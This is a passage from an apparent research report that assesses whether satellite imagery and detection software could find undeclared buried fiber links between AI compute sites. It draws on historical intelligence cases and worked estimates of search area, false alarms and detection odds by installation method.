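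That calculation wrongly treats errors as random. False detections tend to follow other lines, such as streams, fences and field edges. Software can also find a convincing path by chance if it tries millions of them. If an analyst gives it two compute sites to connect, it will always return a best-scoring path, even if no cable exists. One safeguard is to run the same search between many random pairs of points in similar terrain. If the path between the compute sites scores no better than most of those, it is weak evidence.

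SMART offers little help with this step because Kitware's system groups pixels into site outlines, and its task doesn't require linking one site to another 5 km away.

### General-purpose models

Training a network from scratch takes thousands of labeled examples, and that many don't exist for fiber construction. Earth-observation foundation models reduce that need. Developers first train them on huge numbers of unlabeled satellite images, using tasks such as filling in a hidden part of an image or working out which of two images came first. The model learns to turn each piece of land into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes its appearance. A small set of labeled examples can then be enough to adapt the model to a particular task.

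Greenwell and colleagues' system averaged an F1 score of 30.5% when trained from scratch on images alone. The average rose to 36% when they added features from two other networks, one that had learned to put images in order and one that mapped land cover. Crall and colleagues later noticed that a model trained with pretrained features kept its better performance even after they removed those features.

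Another test, the Onera Satellite Change Detection set, involves marking changes such as new buildings and roads in pairs of Sentinel-2 images of 24 cities. A pretrained model called DINO-MC reached an F1 score of 52%, compared with 49% for the best earlier network using the same three color channels. These gains are useful, but they apply to urban change at 10 m resolution.

The newer models may be too coarse for cable work. Google DeepMind's AlphaEarth Foundations, released in July 2025, describes each 10 m square of land with an embedding of 64 numbers per year. A yearly summary could dilute the signal from a brief spell of bare soil, much as Kitware's yearly median would. Tadesse and colleagues instead use monthly embeddings. One of their methods scores how far a site's embedding departs from its recent pattern. It could be a good starting point for fiber because it needs no training,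 and so no labeled trenches.

Researchers have also begun to use SMART's data with language models that can read images. *Geospatial-Temporal Sensemaking of Remote Sensing Activity Detections with Multimodal Large Language Model* (2026) converts the existing construction labels into training data for these models. It adds no new labels, so the smallest sites are still about 8,000 square meters. Such a model might be more useful for checking alarms than for raising them. It could compare a suspicious line with a permit list, a road map and a dozen earlier images, and explain why the line is probably a water main.

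There seems to be no public test of how well foundation models or language models detect narrow excavation. These models are improving quickly, and better ones can make fuller use of faint evidence, but they cannot detect a trench that left no trace in the image.

### Moving to new terrain and new sensors

A verifier would probably have to train software in one country and use it in another. Greenwell and colleagues ran a similar test by applying their SMART model to the Onera images without retraining. Its accuracy was 95%, but its F1 score was 8%. Most pixels in the test hadn't changed, so a model could classify nearly all of them correctly while missing most of the real changes. A short round of retraining raised the F1 score to 43%.

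Much of that failure came from a change of task. The model had learned to ignore roads when it was trained on SMART, but the Onera labels include them. Any software trained on buildings would have the same difficulty in a search for fiber construction.

A network can do poorly on unfamiliar terrain even when its task stays the same. In 2021, interns at SkyTruth, a conservation group that works with satellite images, trained a network to find roads in Sentinel-2 images. SkyTruth's *Remote sensing for road detection Part 1* explains that they wanted to catch new roads early because mining, logging and poaching often follow. They labeled more than 5,200 image squares, mostly in Colorado, Utah, New Mexico and Texas, where roads usually look pale against brown ground. The network did poorly in dark forest and in light, sandy desert, so the team added about 1,000 examples from different landscapes.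 A fiber model trained only on dry-weather images could also do poorly after rain, because moisture changes a trench's contrast.

Scores fell less when Greenwell and colleagues removed a sensor that their models had already trained on. Taking away either Landsat or Sentinel-2 lowered the F1 scores of their two models trained from scratch by only 1 to 5 points. But this is an easier test than adding an unfamiliar sensor. A SMART site also covers at least nine Landsat pixels, whereas a fiber strip would fill about 15% of one pixel's width.

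Detection software can sometimes work surprisingly well on images it wasn't built for. Glazunova and colleagues reused software that other researchers had built to find craters on other planets. After they adjusted the brightness and contrast of the Ukrainian images to resemble the planetary ones, the software could detect shell craters. Cable trenches are probably harder to detect this way. A round pit looks much the same anywhere, but a trench is a thin line, and most landscapes already contain many thin lines.

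### What a fiber dataset would need

Finished cable routes could supply the missing labels. Zayo's line through Prineville is a good candidate because the environmental assessments describe its route and methods, and crews built it while Planet was photographing nearly all land every day. Its 622 miles would fill about 1,300 images if each were 770 m across, like those of Ochs and colleagues. That is almost as many images as their whole dataset. California's planned highway network could add far more variety in climate and vegetation.

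Published routes would need some work before they could be used as training labels. A plan may place the cable on the wrong side of the road, and an error of 10 m would put a label for a 4.6 m strip entirely on undisturbed ground. Builders' final survey maps would be better. The dataset would also need the installation method and working dates for each stretch, since a date given only as "2023" is too imprecise for training software to recognize soil that was bare for six weeks.

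The labels must come from those records rather than from what people can see. SMART's labelers had to find their sites by searching Google Earth because construction databases were often incomplete or unavailable. That was reasonable for factories, which are hard to overlook. A cable test has to include stretches that are invisible in every image and count them as misses, which the test by Ochs and colleagues could not ensure.

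Such a dataset would also need many examples of lines that aren't fiber, including water mains, farm drains and resurfaced road shoulders, as well as long stretches where nothing happened. SkyTruth's interns labeled roads by tracing the middle of each one and letting software widen the line by 5 or 8 m. The same method could save time here because it is much faster than drawing both edges.

The test should hold back whole routes, so that software can't train on one kilometer and take its exam on the next. It should also be large enough to give a precise answer. If the true recall R is about 80%, the number of independent stretches needed to measure it to within 10 percentage points is roughly

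1.96² × R × (1 − R) ÷ 0.1² = 3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.01 ≈ 62.

Testing trenching, plowing and drilling separately in cropland, grassland, forest, desert and roadside verges would take 15 times as many stretches, or about 930. Neighboring stretches share the same crew, soil and weather, so 62 of them provide less evidence than 62 independent stretches, and the organizers would need several routes.

Old images may be the scarcest input. In *Utilizing Satellite Imagery Datasets and Machine Learning Data Models*, McCullough, Feng and colleagues (2020) chose a stretch of the new railway between Addis Ababa and Djibouti because they could check their results against the finished track. The high-resolution archive had several views from before and after construction but few from its early stages. An archive with so few images of early railway construction will have even fewer of cable crews at work.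 Planet's daily archive could fill part of the gap at 3 m resolution. To get 30 cm images of fresh trenches, someone would have to choose a line that is about to be built and order the images while crews are working.

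## Case reports: buried cables found in satellite images

Analysts have spotted buried cables in satellite images since the 1960s, and some of their reports are now public. Nearly all of these reports concern military cables. The early ones predate fiber, but crews buried copper cable in similar trenches, so the marks on the ground should be comparable.

### Cable trenches at Soviet bases

In the mid-1960s, the CIA asked the National Photographic Interpretation Center (NPIC), which studied reconnaissance photographs for the US intelligence agencies, to find the sites from which Soviet commanders would control their nuclear missiles. NPIC's *Hardened Central Command Facilities Moskva Area, USSR* (1966) includes layout drawings of sites near Moscow, two of which mark a "cable scar." Trees hid one of these sites, Naro-Fominsk, from people on the ground, so satellites could detect such scars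 outside deserts too.

The analysts mainly looked for control buildings under mounds of earth and for antennas buried just below the surface. They did not identify the sites from the scars. At a third site, Novopetrovskoye, they noticed a long scar south of a control building and thought it might mark a buried power line.

A few years later, the center mapped a whole communications network at Kapustin Yar, a missile range on the steppe of southern Russia. NPIC's *Communications Facilities at the Kapustin Yar SAM Test Range*, a memorandum from about 1970, answered a request from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. According to the memorandum, land cables joined ten tracking facilities, a precision radar, an electronics test facility and a communications center, which relayed messages to more distant sites by radio. The memorandum does not explain how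 the analysts recognized the cables, and it cites no confirmation from human sources or intercepts. It is therefore better evidence of what American intelligence believed it could map than of how visible the trenches were.

NPIC's *Imagery Analysis of SS-X-16/-20 Activity at Three Deployed SSM Complexes* (1977) shows how analysts used cable trenches as evidence. The Soviet Union was preparing to deploy new mobile missiles, and between late 1975 and October 1976 satellites photographed 68 buildings going up at three old launch sites. The analysts thought that garages with three bays would hold support vehicles and that single garages would hold missile launchers. At one site in the western Soviet Union, cable trenches ran from a three-bay garage to three single garages. Because the number of bays matched the number of single garages, the connection suggested that each launcher might have its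 own support vehicle.

The analysts could not see where some of the trenches led. In one case they saw trenches leaving the three-bay garages but could not confirm that they reached the single garages. They also could not work out how seven of the single garages connected to the rest of their launch site. All these garages stood inside the security fences of sites the analysts already knew well. A cable route between two cities would present the same problem over hundreds of kilometers.

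Cables helped analysts infer the purpose of an unusual silo at Kapustin Yar. The CIA's *New Command and Control Silo, Serpukhov, USSR* (1980) compares three silos of similar design, including this one, which was finished by early 1978. It had no door or tunnel for people, so the analysts took it to be a housing for electronics. Cables connected it to a command building and to two communications towers associated with the SS-20, a mobile intermediate-range missile. Other cables ran from the command building to both towers and to a concrete apron where antennas stood. The analysts concluded that the silo was probably part of the SS-20 command system. They did not conclude this about the similar silo at Serpukhov, where they had seen no SS-20 activity.

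The cables are the only reason the report gives for linking the Kapustin Yar silo to the SS-20, and the declassified text mentions no agent or intercept that confirmed the link. But the analysts had a much easier job than a verifier would. They already knew about the silo, the towers and the command building, and only had to decide whether these belonged together.

### Two searches that found nothing

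The declassified record also includes an attempt at a task very close to a verifier's. In November 1964 the CIA's missile defense specialists asked its photo analysts whether communication links joined four sites around Moscow, and whether links joined four similar sites at Sary Shagan, a test range in Kazakhstan. The analysts replied four months later in *Determination of Communication Links Between Triad Sites* (CIA, 1965). They had examined the best satellite photographs they had of the Moscow sites and saw nothing connecting the sites to each other or to a large radar nearby. They saw no links at Sary Shagan either, but the ground there had so many scars, poles and masts that they considered it impossible to confirm or rule out a connection.

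Sites in the same defense system usually have to communicate, so the analysts may well have missed buried cables. But the Soviets could also have used radio, or might not have laid the cables yet. The memorandum does not contain enough information to tell which, so nobody can count the result as a miss or a correct negative.

Sary Shagan also suggests that deserts are not always the best place to search. Scars in the desert can last for decades, and at a busy test range old scars can hide a new one.

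NPIC's *USSR Rail Line Search for ICBM Activity* (1964) describes a much larger search, for bases with intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). The analysts examined about 6,275 nautical miles (11,600 km) of Soviet railway. They found no missile activity that earlier reports had missed. They counted only stretches at least 8 nautical miles long with usable photographs for 15 nautical miles on both sides. If none of these strips overlapped, the area would be

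6,275 × 30 ≈ 188,000 square nautical miles, or about 650,000 square kilometers.

The photographs also had to be good enough for the analysts to determine "with a 95 percent degree of confidence" whether a missile complex was present. That figure applied only if the complex resembled launch areas the analysts had already seen at the Tyuratam test center, and if they could make out a support facility, a road pattern and at least one launch area. It might not apply to a base built to a new design or one whose roads were hidden by trees.

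Even when both conditions hold, the number is less reassuring than it sounds. If 95% is the chance of noticing any one complex, and the chances are independent, then the chance of missing at least one of ten is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

The report does not explain how NPIC arrived at its figure, which may be the analysts' judgment. The figure doesn't apply to cables. Analysts can identify a missile complex from several large parts together, whereas a buried cable may have nothing above ground except a small hut every 50 miles.

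The analysts' method of recording their negative result would carry over much better to fiber searches. They drew 23 map overlays showing exactly which railway lines they had searched. A verifier could likewise show another government where the gaps were by listing the stretches of road it had examined, the dates and GSD of the images, and the narrowest disturbance it would expect to notice.

### The cable from Moscow to Troitsk

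The best-confirmed case comes from James Olson, a retired CIA officer, who describes it in *The Nuclear Superhighway*, a Spyscape podcast episode. In the mid-1970s the CIA was intercepting a microwave link between the Soviet defense ministry and a nuclear weapons research center at Troitsk, outside Moscow. Before the Soviets stopped using the link, people talking on it mentioned a new, more secure system.

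Satellite images then revealed a trench along a highway leading toward Troitsk. Olson says the CIA watched crews lay conduit and install manholes about every 50 yards, and also saw spools of cable. Analysts inferred that the Soviets were replacing the radio link with an underground one. Technicians used the images to build a practice manhole in the United States.

Olson later confirmed the find in person. He slipped away from his KGB watchers in disguise, opened one of the manholes and climbed about 20 feet down into water that was at least knee-deep. He found metal-sheathed cables, some four or five inches thick, and recorded signals from them. Other officers later installed a tap, which worked until a former CIA employee betrayed it in 1985.

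This account is one man's recollection, decades later, of an operation that is still partly secret. If it is accurate, it shows that satellites could detect the construction of a cable between two important places, along an ordinary highway in a wet climate. Of the public cases, this one most resembles an undeclared fiber link.

However, the target was unusually large. The route had a manhole every 150 feet, while the Zayo line's plan called for a vault every 2,500 to 3,500 feet, so the route had roughly 20 times as many access points per mile. Its conduit also had to hold cables several times thicker than Zayo's 1.25-inch pipes. And the CIA knew from intercepted conversations where the route started, where it probably ended and roughly when to look. A verifier might get that kind of tip from an informant or a leaked contract, but not from imagery.

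Even sharp images of a known place can leave analysts unsure what they show. In December 1995 American officials were watching cables at a nuclear test site in India. Summaries of their emails in the Wilson Center's *India Update* (1995) describe a thick cable that seemed to have turned into two thinner, connected ones. Two days later the cables looked different again, perhaps because the satellite had photographed them from another angle. One of the officials called the matter "clear as mud," and the National Photographic Interpretation Center (NPIC) wasn't sure of the explanation.

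### Lines in the sand at Pangong Tso

The first case that officials explicitly described as fiber dates from September 2020, when Indian and Chinese troops faced each other along a 70 km front in the Himalayas. *India says China laying cables to bolster communications at border flashpoint* (2020), a Reuters story published by Dawn, quotes unnamed Indian officials who said Chinese troops were laying fiber-optic cable south of the lake Pangong Tso. One official said satellite imagery had shown unusual lines in the sand of the high-altitude desert, which Indian experts and foreign intelligence agencies judged to be communication cables in trenches. Another said Indian intelligence had noticed similar cables north of the lake about a month earlier.

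The officials did not identify the satellite or explain how anyone knew that the cables contained fiber. China denied the report the next day, according to Military Periscope's *Government Denies Installing Fiber-Optic Cables On Disputed Border* (2020). India had an interest in portraying the Chinese troops as settling in, and China had an interest in denying it, so neither government's word is enough to establish whether China installed fiber-optic cables.

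This is the only case in which the lines themselves seem to have been the first clue. In the others, analysts noticed a building, a missile site or a conversation first and the cable afterward. Even here, they had reason to search the area, since thousands of soldiers were camped there and India was watching it closely.

### The silo field at Yumen

In 2021 Decker Eveleth found 120 missile silos under construction near Yumen in northwest China. In *Chinese ICBM Silos*, Lewis and Eveleth (2021) report that the field covered about 700 square miles (1,800 square kilometers), with silos about 3 km apart. They also saw several partly buried buildings that might be launch control facilities. Trenches connected each building to ten silos, and Lewis and Eveleth presumed the trenches were for communications cables.

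Eveleth made the discovery in Planet's near-daily 3 m images. A sharper image covered only about 30 square miles, so imaging the whole field once would have taken at least 24. The field's existence was also not yet public. Lewis and Eveleth argue that they could not have detected and characterized the field without frequent images of wide areas.

But they recognized the site by the shelters over the silos, which were the same kind they had seen at a Chinese training area near Jilantai. *A Closer Look at China’s Missile Silo Construction* (2021), by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), estimates that the most common type of shelter covers 4,125 square meters, or about 460 pixels in a 3 m image. Yumen is therefore good evidence that daily 3 m images can reveal rows of very large shelters in a desert, but much weaker evidence that they would reveal a trench that doesn't lead to one.

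The analysts also dated the start of the work too late. They first said that construction began after February 2021. Most of it did, but older images showed that it had started in March 2020. According to FAS, crews put up 11 solid shelters at Yumen between March and October 2020, and similar ones elsewhere measured about 32 by 66 m. The analysts had overlooked nearly a year of construction in archived images, probably including several buildings of that size. A clear image doesn't guarantee detection, even when the object is hundreds of times wider than a trench.

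Later images strengthened the case for silos. By November 2021 the builders had removed the shelters from at least 29 sites at Yumen, exposing what looked like silo hatches, and American military officials appeared to confirm that the fields were for missiles. Nobody seems to have confirmed what was in the trenches. At Jilantai, FAS saw markings on the ground that could have come from buried command cables or power lines. Near Hami, where China was building another silo field, an underground cable appeared to run from a tunnel complex to the silos.

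FAS also found structures elsewhere in China arranged much like the silo fields, though closer together, but sharper images showed that they were wind turbines. Wind farms also have buried cables between their turbines, so a search for dense trench networks would probably turn up many wind farms.

### The octagons southwest of Hami

The most recent case is also in China's northwestern desert. Torode, Chen and Kawoosa (2026), in *China is building launch pads near its nuclear missile silos*, describe satellite images of two octagonal bases built over the previous six years, about 140 and 230 km southwest of the Hami silos. Dirt roads and conduits run from each base far into the desert and connect to more than 80 concrete pads. Security scholars told Reuters that the pads could hold air-defense missiles, electronic-warfare equipment or, in some cases, mobile nuclear missiles.

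Two of the analysts, Hans Kristensen and Alexander Neill, said the conduits may contain fiber-optic cables. Reuters does not report their reasons, but the layout is consistent with this because the conduits join each base to outposts that would probably need to communicate with it. China's defense ministry did not answer questions about the images, and the Pentagon would not comment on intelligence matters.

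Researchers had already described the octagons, but Reuters was the first to report how far the network of pads extended. Conspicuous bases had drawn attention to the area for some time before anyone published a description of the thinner lines around them.

Another scholar, Tong Zhao, saw a real possibility that the octagons help command the Hami silos. If so, messages would have to cross at least 140 km of desert. Torode and colleagues mention railheads that connect the octagons to the silos, but they describe no cable between them. The link could go by satellite or microwave, since the northern octagon has dishes and two large towers. A cable could also run beside the railway, in a trench that nobody has noticed or thought worth reporting.

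### What the finds have in common

| Case | Ground | What analysts noticed first | Independent confirmation of the cable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command sites near Moscow, 1966 | Partly forest | Antennas and earth-covered buildings | None published |
| Kapustin Yar network, about 1970 | Steppe | Not stated | None published |
| Missile garages, 1977 | Old launch sites | The garages | None published |
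| Kapustin Yar silo, 1980 | Steppe | The silo | None published |
| Moscow–Troitsk, 1970s | Highway verge | Intercepted conversations | An officer entered a manhole |
| Pangong Tso, 2020 | High-altitude desert | Lines in the sand | Foreign agencies, according to an unnamed official |
| Yumen, 2021 | Desert | Shelters over the silos | None published |
| Octagons, 2026 | Desert | The bases | None published |

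Most of the cables ran through dry or open country, with the main exceptions around Moscow. Nearly all the cables served a conspicuous site, such as a silo or a radar, and in most cases someone was already studying the site for another reason.

Many of the cables also belonged to dense local networks, which are far easier to come across than a single long line. If all 120 silos at Yumen were connected in groups of ten, each group would need about nine links of 3 km, so the whole field would have roughly

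12 groups × 9 links × 3 km ≈ 320 km of trench.

The field has about 0.18 km of trench per square kilometer. A single 500 km cable in a region 500 km on each side averages 0.002 km per square kilometer, about a ninetieth as much. A repeated pattern also makes the trenches easier to find, because an analyst who recognizes one control facility with trenches to ten silos knows what to look for around the next.

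A link between two large compute sites would share some of these advantages, because the sites would be conspicuous and an agreement would give analysts a reason to watch them. But the cable would probably be a single line, much of it beside roads or through farmland, and most of it would be far from anything analysts had a reason to study. The cases therefore support watching the ground near the sites more than searching the land between them.

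### The cables that nobody reported

A cable that analysts miss leaves no report of its discovery. The published cases are therefore a selection of successes, and they cannot reveal how often searches succeed. Suppose crews lay 20 cables at desert bases and 200 along ordinary roads. Analysts find eight of the desert cables, or 40%, and two of the roadside ones, or 1%. The public record would then contain ten successful finds, mostly in deserts, although overall recall was only

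10 ÷ 220 ≈ 4.5%.

Ten reported finds could come from 12 buried cables or from many more. Readers can't tell which without knowing how many cables crews laid.

Other detection failures sometimes become obvious later, as when India's nuclear tests of May 1998 took American intelligence by surprise. Satellite images could have given a warning, but nobody analyzed them in time, and India had also hidden its preparations much better than in 1995, according to Business Standard (2013). A hidden cable, by contrast, could carry data for years without any event that would prompt analysts to look at the old images again.

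FAS similarly warns against confirmation bias in the search for silos, particularly if there are more sites that nobody has spotted yet. Analysts who learned to recognize silos by their inflatable shelters could easily miss one built under something else.

Secrecy biases the record in the opposite direction, because governments have good reason to hide what their satellites can detect. The CIA, for example, would have gained nothing by announcing that it had found the Troitsk cable. National agencies may have found many more cables than the public cases suggest, but the public also doesn't know how many they missed, so unreported finds wouldn't show that their recall is high.

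There seems to be no published case of satellite imagery revealing a civilian long-distance fiber route or a link between data centers. The lack of cases is weak evidence that it can't be done, because few people have had a reason to try. Companies advertise their routes to customers, and permits and environmental assessments often describe the routes in detail.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) describes a public database that combines satellite images with permits to estimate the computing capacity, power use and construction timelines of large AI data centers. Researchers seeking a first case of buried fiber found in satellite images could start at those sites and look for fresh trenches leading away from them.

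## A worked search for an undeclared route between two compute sites

Suppose a verifier knows of two compute sites 1,000 km apart and suspects that crews are laying a cable between them. The earlier evidence supports a rough estimate of what a search would involve, although several inputs have to be guesses, each marked "assumed."

### How much ground the route could cross

Cables seldom run straight, so the route could be up to 1,200 km long, an assumed 20% more than the straight-line distance. The research firm RVA made a similar allowance in its estimates in the Fiber Broadband Association's *The Underappreciated Need to Enable AI and Data Center Growth* (2025), adding 15% to straight-line distances because builders can't get a straight path across other people's land.

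At any point on such a route, the distances to the two sites add up to 1,200 km or less. All the points that meet this condition form an ellipse with a site at each focus. The ellipse reaches 600 km from its center to either end, and

√(600² − 500²) ≈ 332 km

from its center to either side. Its area is

π × 600 × 332 ≈ 625,000 km²,

somewhat more than mainland France. If the route could be 50% longer than the straight line, the area would grow to 1.3 million km².

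The area also grows with the square of the distance between the sites, so it is only about 6,250 km² for sites 100 km apart. Some real sites are even closer. Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024), in *Multi-Datacenter Training*, describe three Google sites around Omaha about 15 miles apart, with a fourth some 50 miles away in Lincoln. For two sites 15 miles apart, the ellipse covers about 360 km².

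At an assumed rate of one false alarm per 1,000 km² per week, the large ellipse would produce about 625 a week and the 100 km ellipse about six. This rate is optimistic, since the false alarms in the German pipeline test work out to roughly 850 per 1,000 km² per comparison. To reach the assumed rate, the software would have to discard nearly everything that isn't a long, thin line.

### The ground around the sites

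The verifier could instead watch all the ground inside a circle around each site, which any cable leaving the site has to cross. If the radius is 5 km (assumed), at least 5 km of the cable lies inside each circle, and the two circles cover

2 × π × 5² ≈ 157 km².

At the same false-alarm rate, that is about one alarm every six weeks.

POTs and PANs' *Rising Costs of Broadband Construction* (2026), a blog post about an industry survey, reports that a crew of seven can build about 1,585 feet of buried fiber a day. At that pace, one crew would take about ten working days to build 5 km. The full 1,200 km would take about 2,500 crew-days, or 25 weeks for an assumed 20 crews working five days a week.

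Smaller circles are more efficient, because halving the radius halves the length of cable inside but cuts the area to a quarter. However, each circle has to contain the whole site. Epoch AI generally counts buildings less than 10 km apart as one data center, and a site that spread out would need a larger circle. Two circles with a 10 km radius cover 628 km² and would produce an alarm about every 11 days.

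Circles also become more attractive as the number of sites grows. Epoch AI lists 96 AI data centers, which form 4,560 possible pairs. Searching an ellipse for every pair would cover much of the world's inhabited land. Searching circles around all 96 sites would cover about 7,500 km² and produce seven or eight alarms a week.

This method fails if existing conduit crosses the circle, because the cable can run through it without digging. A partly new route could use existing conduit near the sites and need digging only in between, where the verifier has the most land to search.

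Construction near a new compute site is also unusually heavy, with crews building roads, water mains and power connections. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes a dark line that appeared across the Ajman data center site in the United Arab Emirates in a free Sentinel-2 image from October 2024. A sharper image a month later showed that the line was the beginning of a paved road.

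### How much ordinary digging there is

American records give a better idea of how many unrelated trenches a search might turn up. Before digging, people call a notification center so that utilities can mark their buried lines. Virginia's center received 1,683,654 of these locate requests in 2025 (Virginia 811, 2026). The most common reason was installing conduit, followed by installing fiber and then fences, which had been the most common reason for years.

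Virginia has about 102,000 km² of land, which works out to about 16.5 requests per square kilometer per year. At that density, the two 5 km circles would have about 50 requests a week.

Virginia is fairly densely populated. NULCA represents the contractors who mark the lines, and its *This System is Designed to Fail. We’re Done Pretending Otherwise* gives a national total of more than 43.5 million requests in a year. Spread evenly over the country's land, that comes to about 14 requests a week in the circles and 57,000 in the large ellipse.

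Not every request produces a visible trench. Some never lead to any digging, according to NULCA, and in California 40% are renewals of earlier requests. Many of the rest are for small jobs. But the totals help to check the assumed false-alarm rate. The national average is about 91 requests per 1,000 km² per week, so to stay at one false alarm per 1,000 km², the software could mistake only one in 91 for a cable, and harvests, floods and clouds could not cause any false alarms.

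Some of the unrelated trenches will also contain fiber. RVA forecasts about 92,000 miles of new long-distance routes and data center connections in the United States between 2025 and 2029. The Fiber Broadband Association wants easier permits for such work and acknowledges that exact data are unavailable, so the forecast may be high. If crews spread the work evenly across the country and over the five years, they would lay about 980 km inside the ellipse during the 25 weeks of secret construction, which is roughly the length of the secret route.

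The forecast leaves out fiber to homes, which is a much larger business. According to POTs and PANs, American companies extended fiber past 11.8 million homes in 2025, including homes that already had another fiber network.

China builds even more. China Electronics News reports 2.113 million km of new optical cable in 2025. At the country's average density, an ellipse would get about 2,600 km a week. This is an upper limit on digging, since the total presumably includes cable on poles and in existing conduit.

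### Sorting the alarms

A verifier can discard many alarms without visiting them, for example by checking whether the disturbance continues. Disturbance from a garden drain or house connection soon stops, whereas disturbance from a long-distance cable should reappear farther along. Suppose that 10% of the false alarms belong to lines at least 5 km long.

Another test is direction. A route that always runs at an angle of 34 degrees to the straight line between the sites is 20% longer than that line, because 1 ÷ cos 34° ≈ 1.2. The verifier could therefore keep lines within 34 degrees of the direct bearing. If false lines point in random directions, 37% of them pass:

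(2 × 33.6°) ÷ 180° ≈ 0.37.

This test works better on long lines than on short ones, because a route that follows roads may turn sharply off course for a few kilometers. It doesn't help inside the circles, since a cable can leave a site in any direction and turn later. It also stops being useful when a verifier is watching 96 sites, because almost any line will point toward one of them.

The verifier can then compare the remaining lines with a list of declared works. Suppose the list explains 80% of them (assumed).

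| Alarms remaining | Large ellipse, per week | Two 5 km circles, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Before any tests | 625 | 8.2 |
| After the continuity test | 63 | 0.8 |
| After the direction test | 23 | Not used |
| After matching with declared works | 4.7 | 0.16 |

Searching the ellipse would leave about 117 unexplained lines over the 25 weeks. The Federation of American Scientists puts the price of a recent sharp image at hundreds to several thousand dollars, so a government could easily afford to check them all. Searching the circles would leave about one unexplained line every six years. But at the false-alarm rate in the German test, searching the ellipse would leave nearly 4,000 unexplained lines a week, and the search would probably fail.

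The tests also discard some real cables. If each one keeps 90% of them (assumed), all three together keep 0.9³ = 73%.

Comparing trenches with declared works is the hardest test to trust. NULCA mentions a single request that covered 464 million square feet (43 km²), more than half the area of one of the circles. A careless verifier might accept it as the explanation for every trench inside. In another case, a company that marks buried lines learned that a major rural fiber project had begun only when its own work fell behind and complaints came in. An agreement would need declarations that give the route, dates and purpose of each trench, and a false purpose could still go undetected.

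Lawful fiber will cause many of the alarms near the sites. According to the Fiber Broadband Association, most operators want cables running in different directions to at least three connection points on the wider network. If crews dig new trenches for all three, a new site will have at least three real fiber routes crossing its circle. Imagery can't show whether one of them continues to the other compute site.

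### How the installation method changes the odds

The chance of detection depends on how long the work is visible and how easy it is to notice. The next table uses the odds calculated earlier for a satellite that passes daily, assuming cloudy days come in runs.

The noticing rates are assumptions loosely based on the software tests. The rate for open trenching is 70%, somewhat lower than the 81% recall on mixed changes in Germany. The rate for plowing is 40%, a little lower than the share of pipeline pixels the software found in Alberta. No comparable test exists for drilling or existing conduit, so those rates are little more than guesses.

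| Method | Days visible (assumed) | Chance of a clear image | Chance of noticing the work in it (assumed) | Detected at one given site | Detected at one or both sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open trenching | 10 | 92% | 70% | 64% | 87% |
| Plowing | 10 | 92% | 40% | 37% | 60% |
| Mostly HDD | 3 | 62% | 15% | 9% | 18% |
| Existing conduit | 1 | 40% | 1% | 0.4% | 0.8% |

The last column treats the two sites as independent. In practice the same company may use the same methods at both ends, which would make it more likely that the verifier misses both.

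Sharper images would probably make the most difference for drilling, because they can show the pits and rigs. If they raised the chance of noticing the work to an assumed 50%, the chance of detecting it at one or both sites would rise from 18% to 52%. They would help very little in detecting routes that use existing conduit.

In the large ellipse, the verifier has far more land to search but also far more cable to find. If a 1,000 km route is treated as 100 stretches of 10 km, each with the same chance of detection as the work at one site, a plowed route would produce about 37 alarms in a line. Over 25 weeks, a random strip of land 1 km wide and 1,000 km long would have about 25 false alarms, usually give or take five. The strip containing the plowed route would have about 62 alarms, far more than chance would explain if false alarms were randomly scattered.

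A mostly drilled route would add only nine alarms, bringing the total to 34. About one in 20 random strips would have at least that many, and the ellipse contains a huge number of possible strips, so the alarm count would not single out the route. In practice, false alarms also follow roads, which makes even the plowed route harder to pick out.

How often each method would be used matters most. According to POTs and PANs, trenching costs 60% more than plowing but only 6% more than directional boring, so plowing is attractive to ordinary builders. In an earlier survey for the Fiber Broadband Association, 16% of respondents put fiber on poles instead of burying it, according to Telecompetitor's *Underground Fiber Deployment Most Expensive and Most Common*.

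Companies rely heavily on existing routes to link AI sites. Zayo is building six new long-distance routes totaling 3,000 miles, including Denver to Chicago and Columbus to Indianapolis. It is also adding fiber along more than 5,000 miles of its existing routes. Casper (2026), in *Zayo, Nvidia Team Up to Expand Fiber for AI Traffic*, reports that the chipmaker Nvidia will use capacity on both. Zayo's chief executive said most of the market is focused on adding fiber to existing routes.

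Existing routes seem to have plenty of room for more fiber. RVA estimates that the average long-distance route in the United States has about ten conduits and that 60% of them are empty. These estimates use rough multipliers, such as three conduits for every company on a route. RVA also expects companies to add 213 million miles of fiber strand by 2029, about half of it (109 million miles) through upgrades to existing routes.

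Suppose, then, that 60% of undeclared links would use existing conduit, 15% open trenching, 15% plowing and 10% drilling (all assumed). The overall chance of detecting a link at one or both of its ends is

0.15 × 87% + 0.15 × 60% + 0.10 × 18% + 0.60 × 0.8% ≈ 24%.

Under the same assumptions, a perfect detector of fresh digging would reach only 40%. Some work on existing routes may involve new trenches, which would raise both figures.

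### How well the endpoints are known

So far the verifier has known where both sites are. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that its public database covered 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* listed 86 sites in September, covering an estimated 44%.

If the database includes any given site with a probability of 46% (assumed, since the estimate measures computing capacity and not sites) and the two ends are independent, it includes both ends of 0.46² ≈ 21% of links. It includes at least one end of

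1 − 0.54² ≈ 71%.

Circles have another advantage here, because drawing an ellipse requires both sites. For a verifier using only the public list, the overall chance of detection falls from 24% to about 13%.

The true chance could be lower still, because sites that someone has tried to hide are less likely to be on the list. Epoch AI finds most sites through company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media, and usually turns to imagery later. For example, its researchers read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, then searched images of the county. They found a large area of freshly cleared land and recognized the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana.

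Large AI data centers usually have visible cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. But Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside and can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Epoch AI also warns that many sites under 100 MW are missing from its data and could together hold a lot of computing capacity. A party trying to get around a cap on site size might well choose such sites.

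The imagery study from the Federation of American Scientists, written by a trained imagery analyst who also worked on Epoch AI's database, gives a more pessimistic assessment of finding sites from scratch. It concludes that optical satellite images are not well suited to the task because the buildings may look too generic. Automated detection remains "primarily conceptual," partly because software would need a great many example images.

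The study found imagery much more useful for following construction at a known site. In April 2025 the company building the Ajman data center announced that its steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel did not seem close to complete until about August. The verifier in this example would also be checking a known area against what a party has declared.

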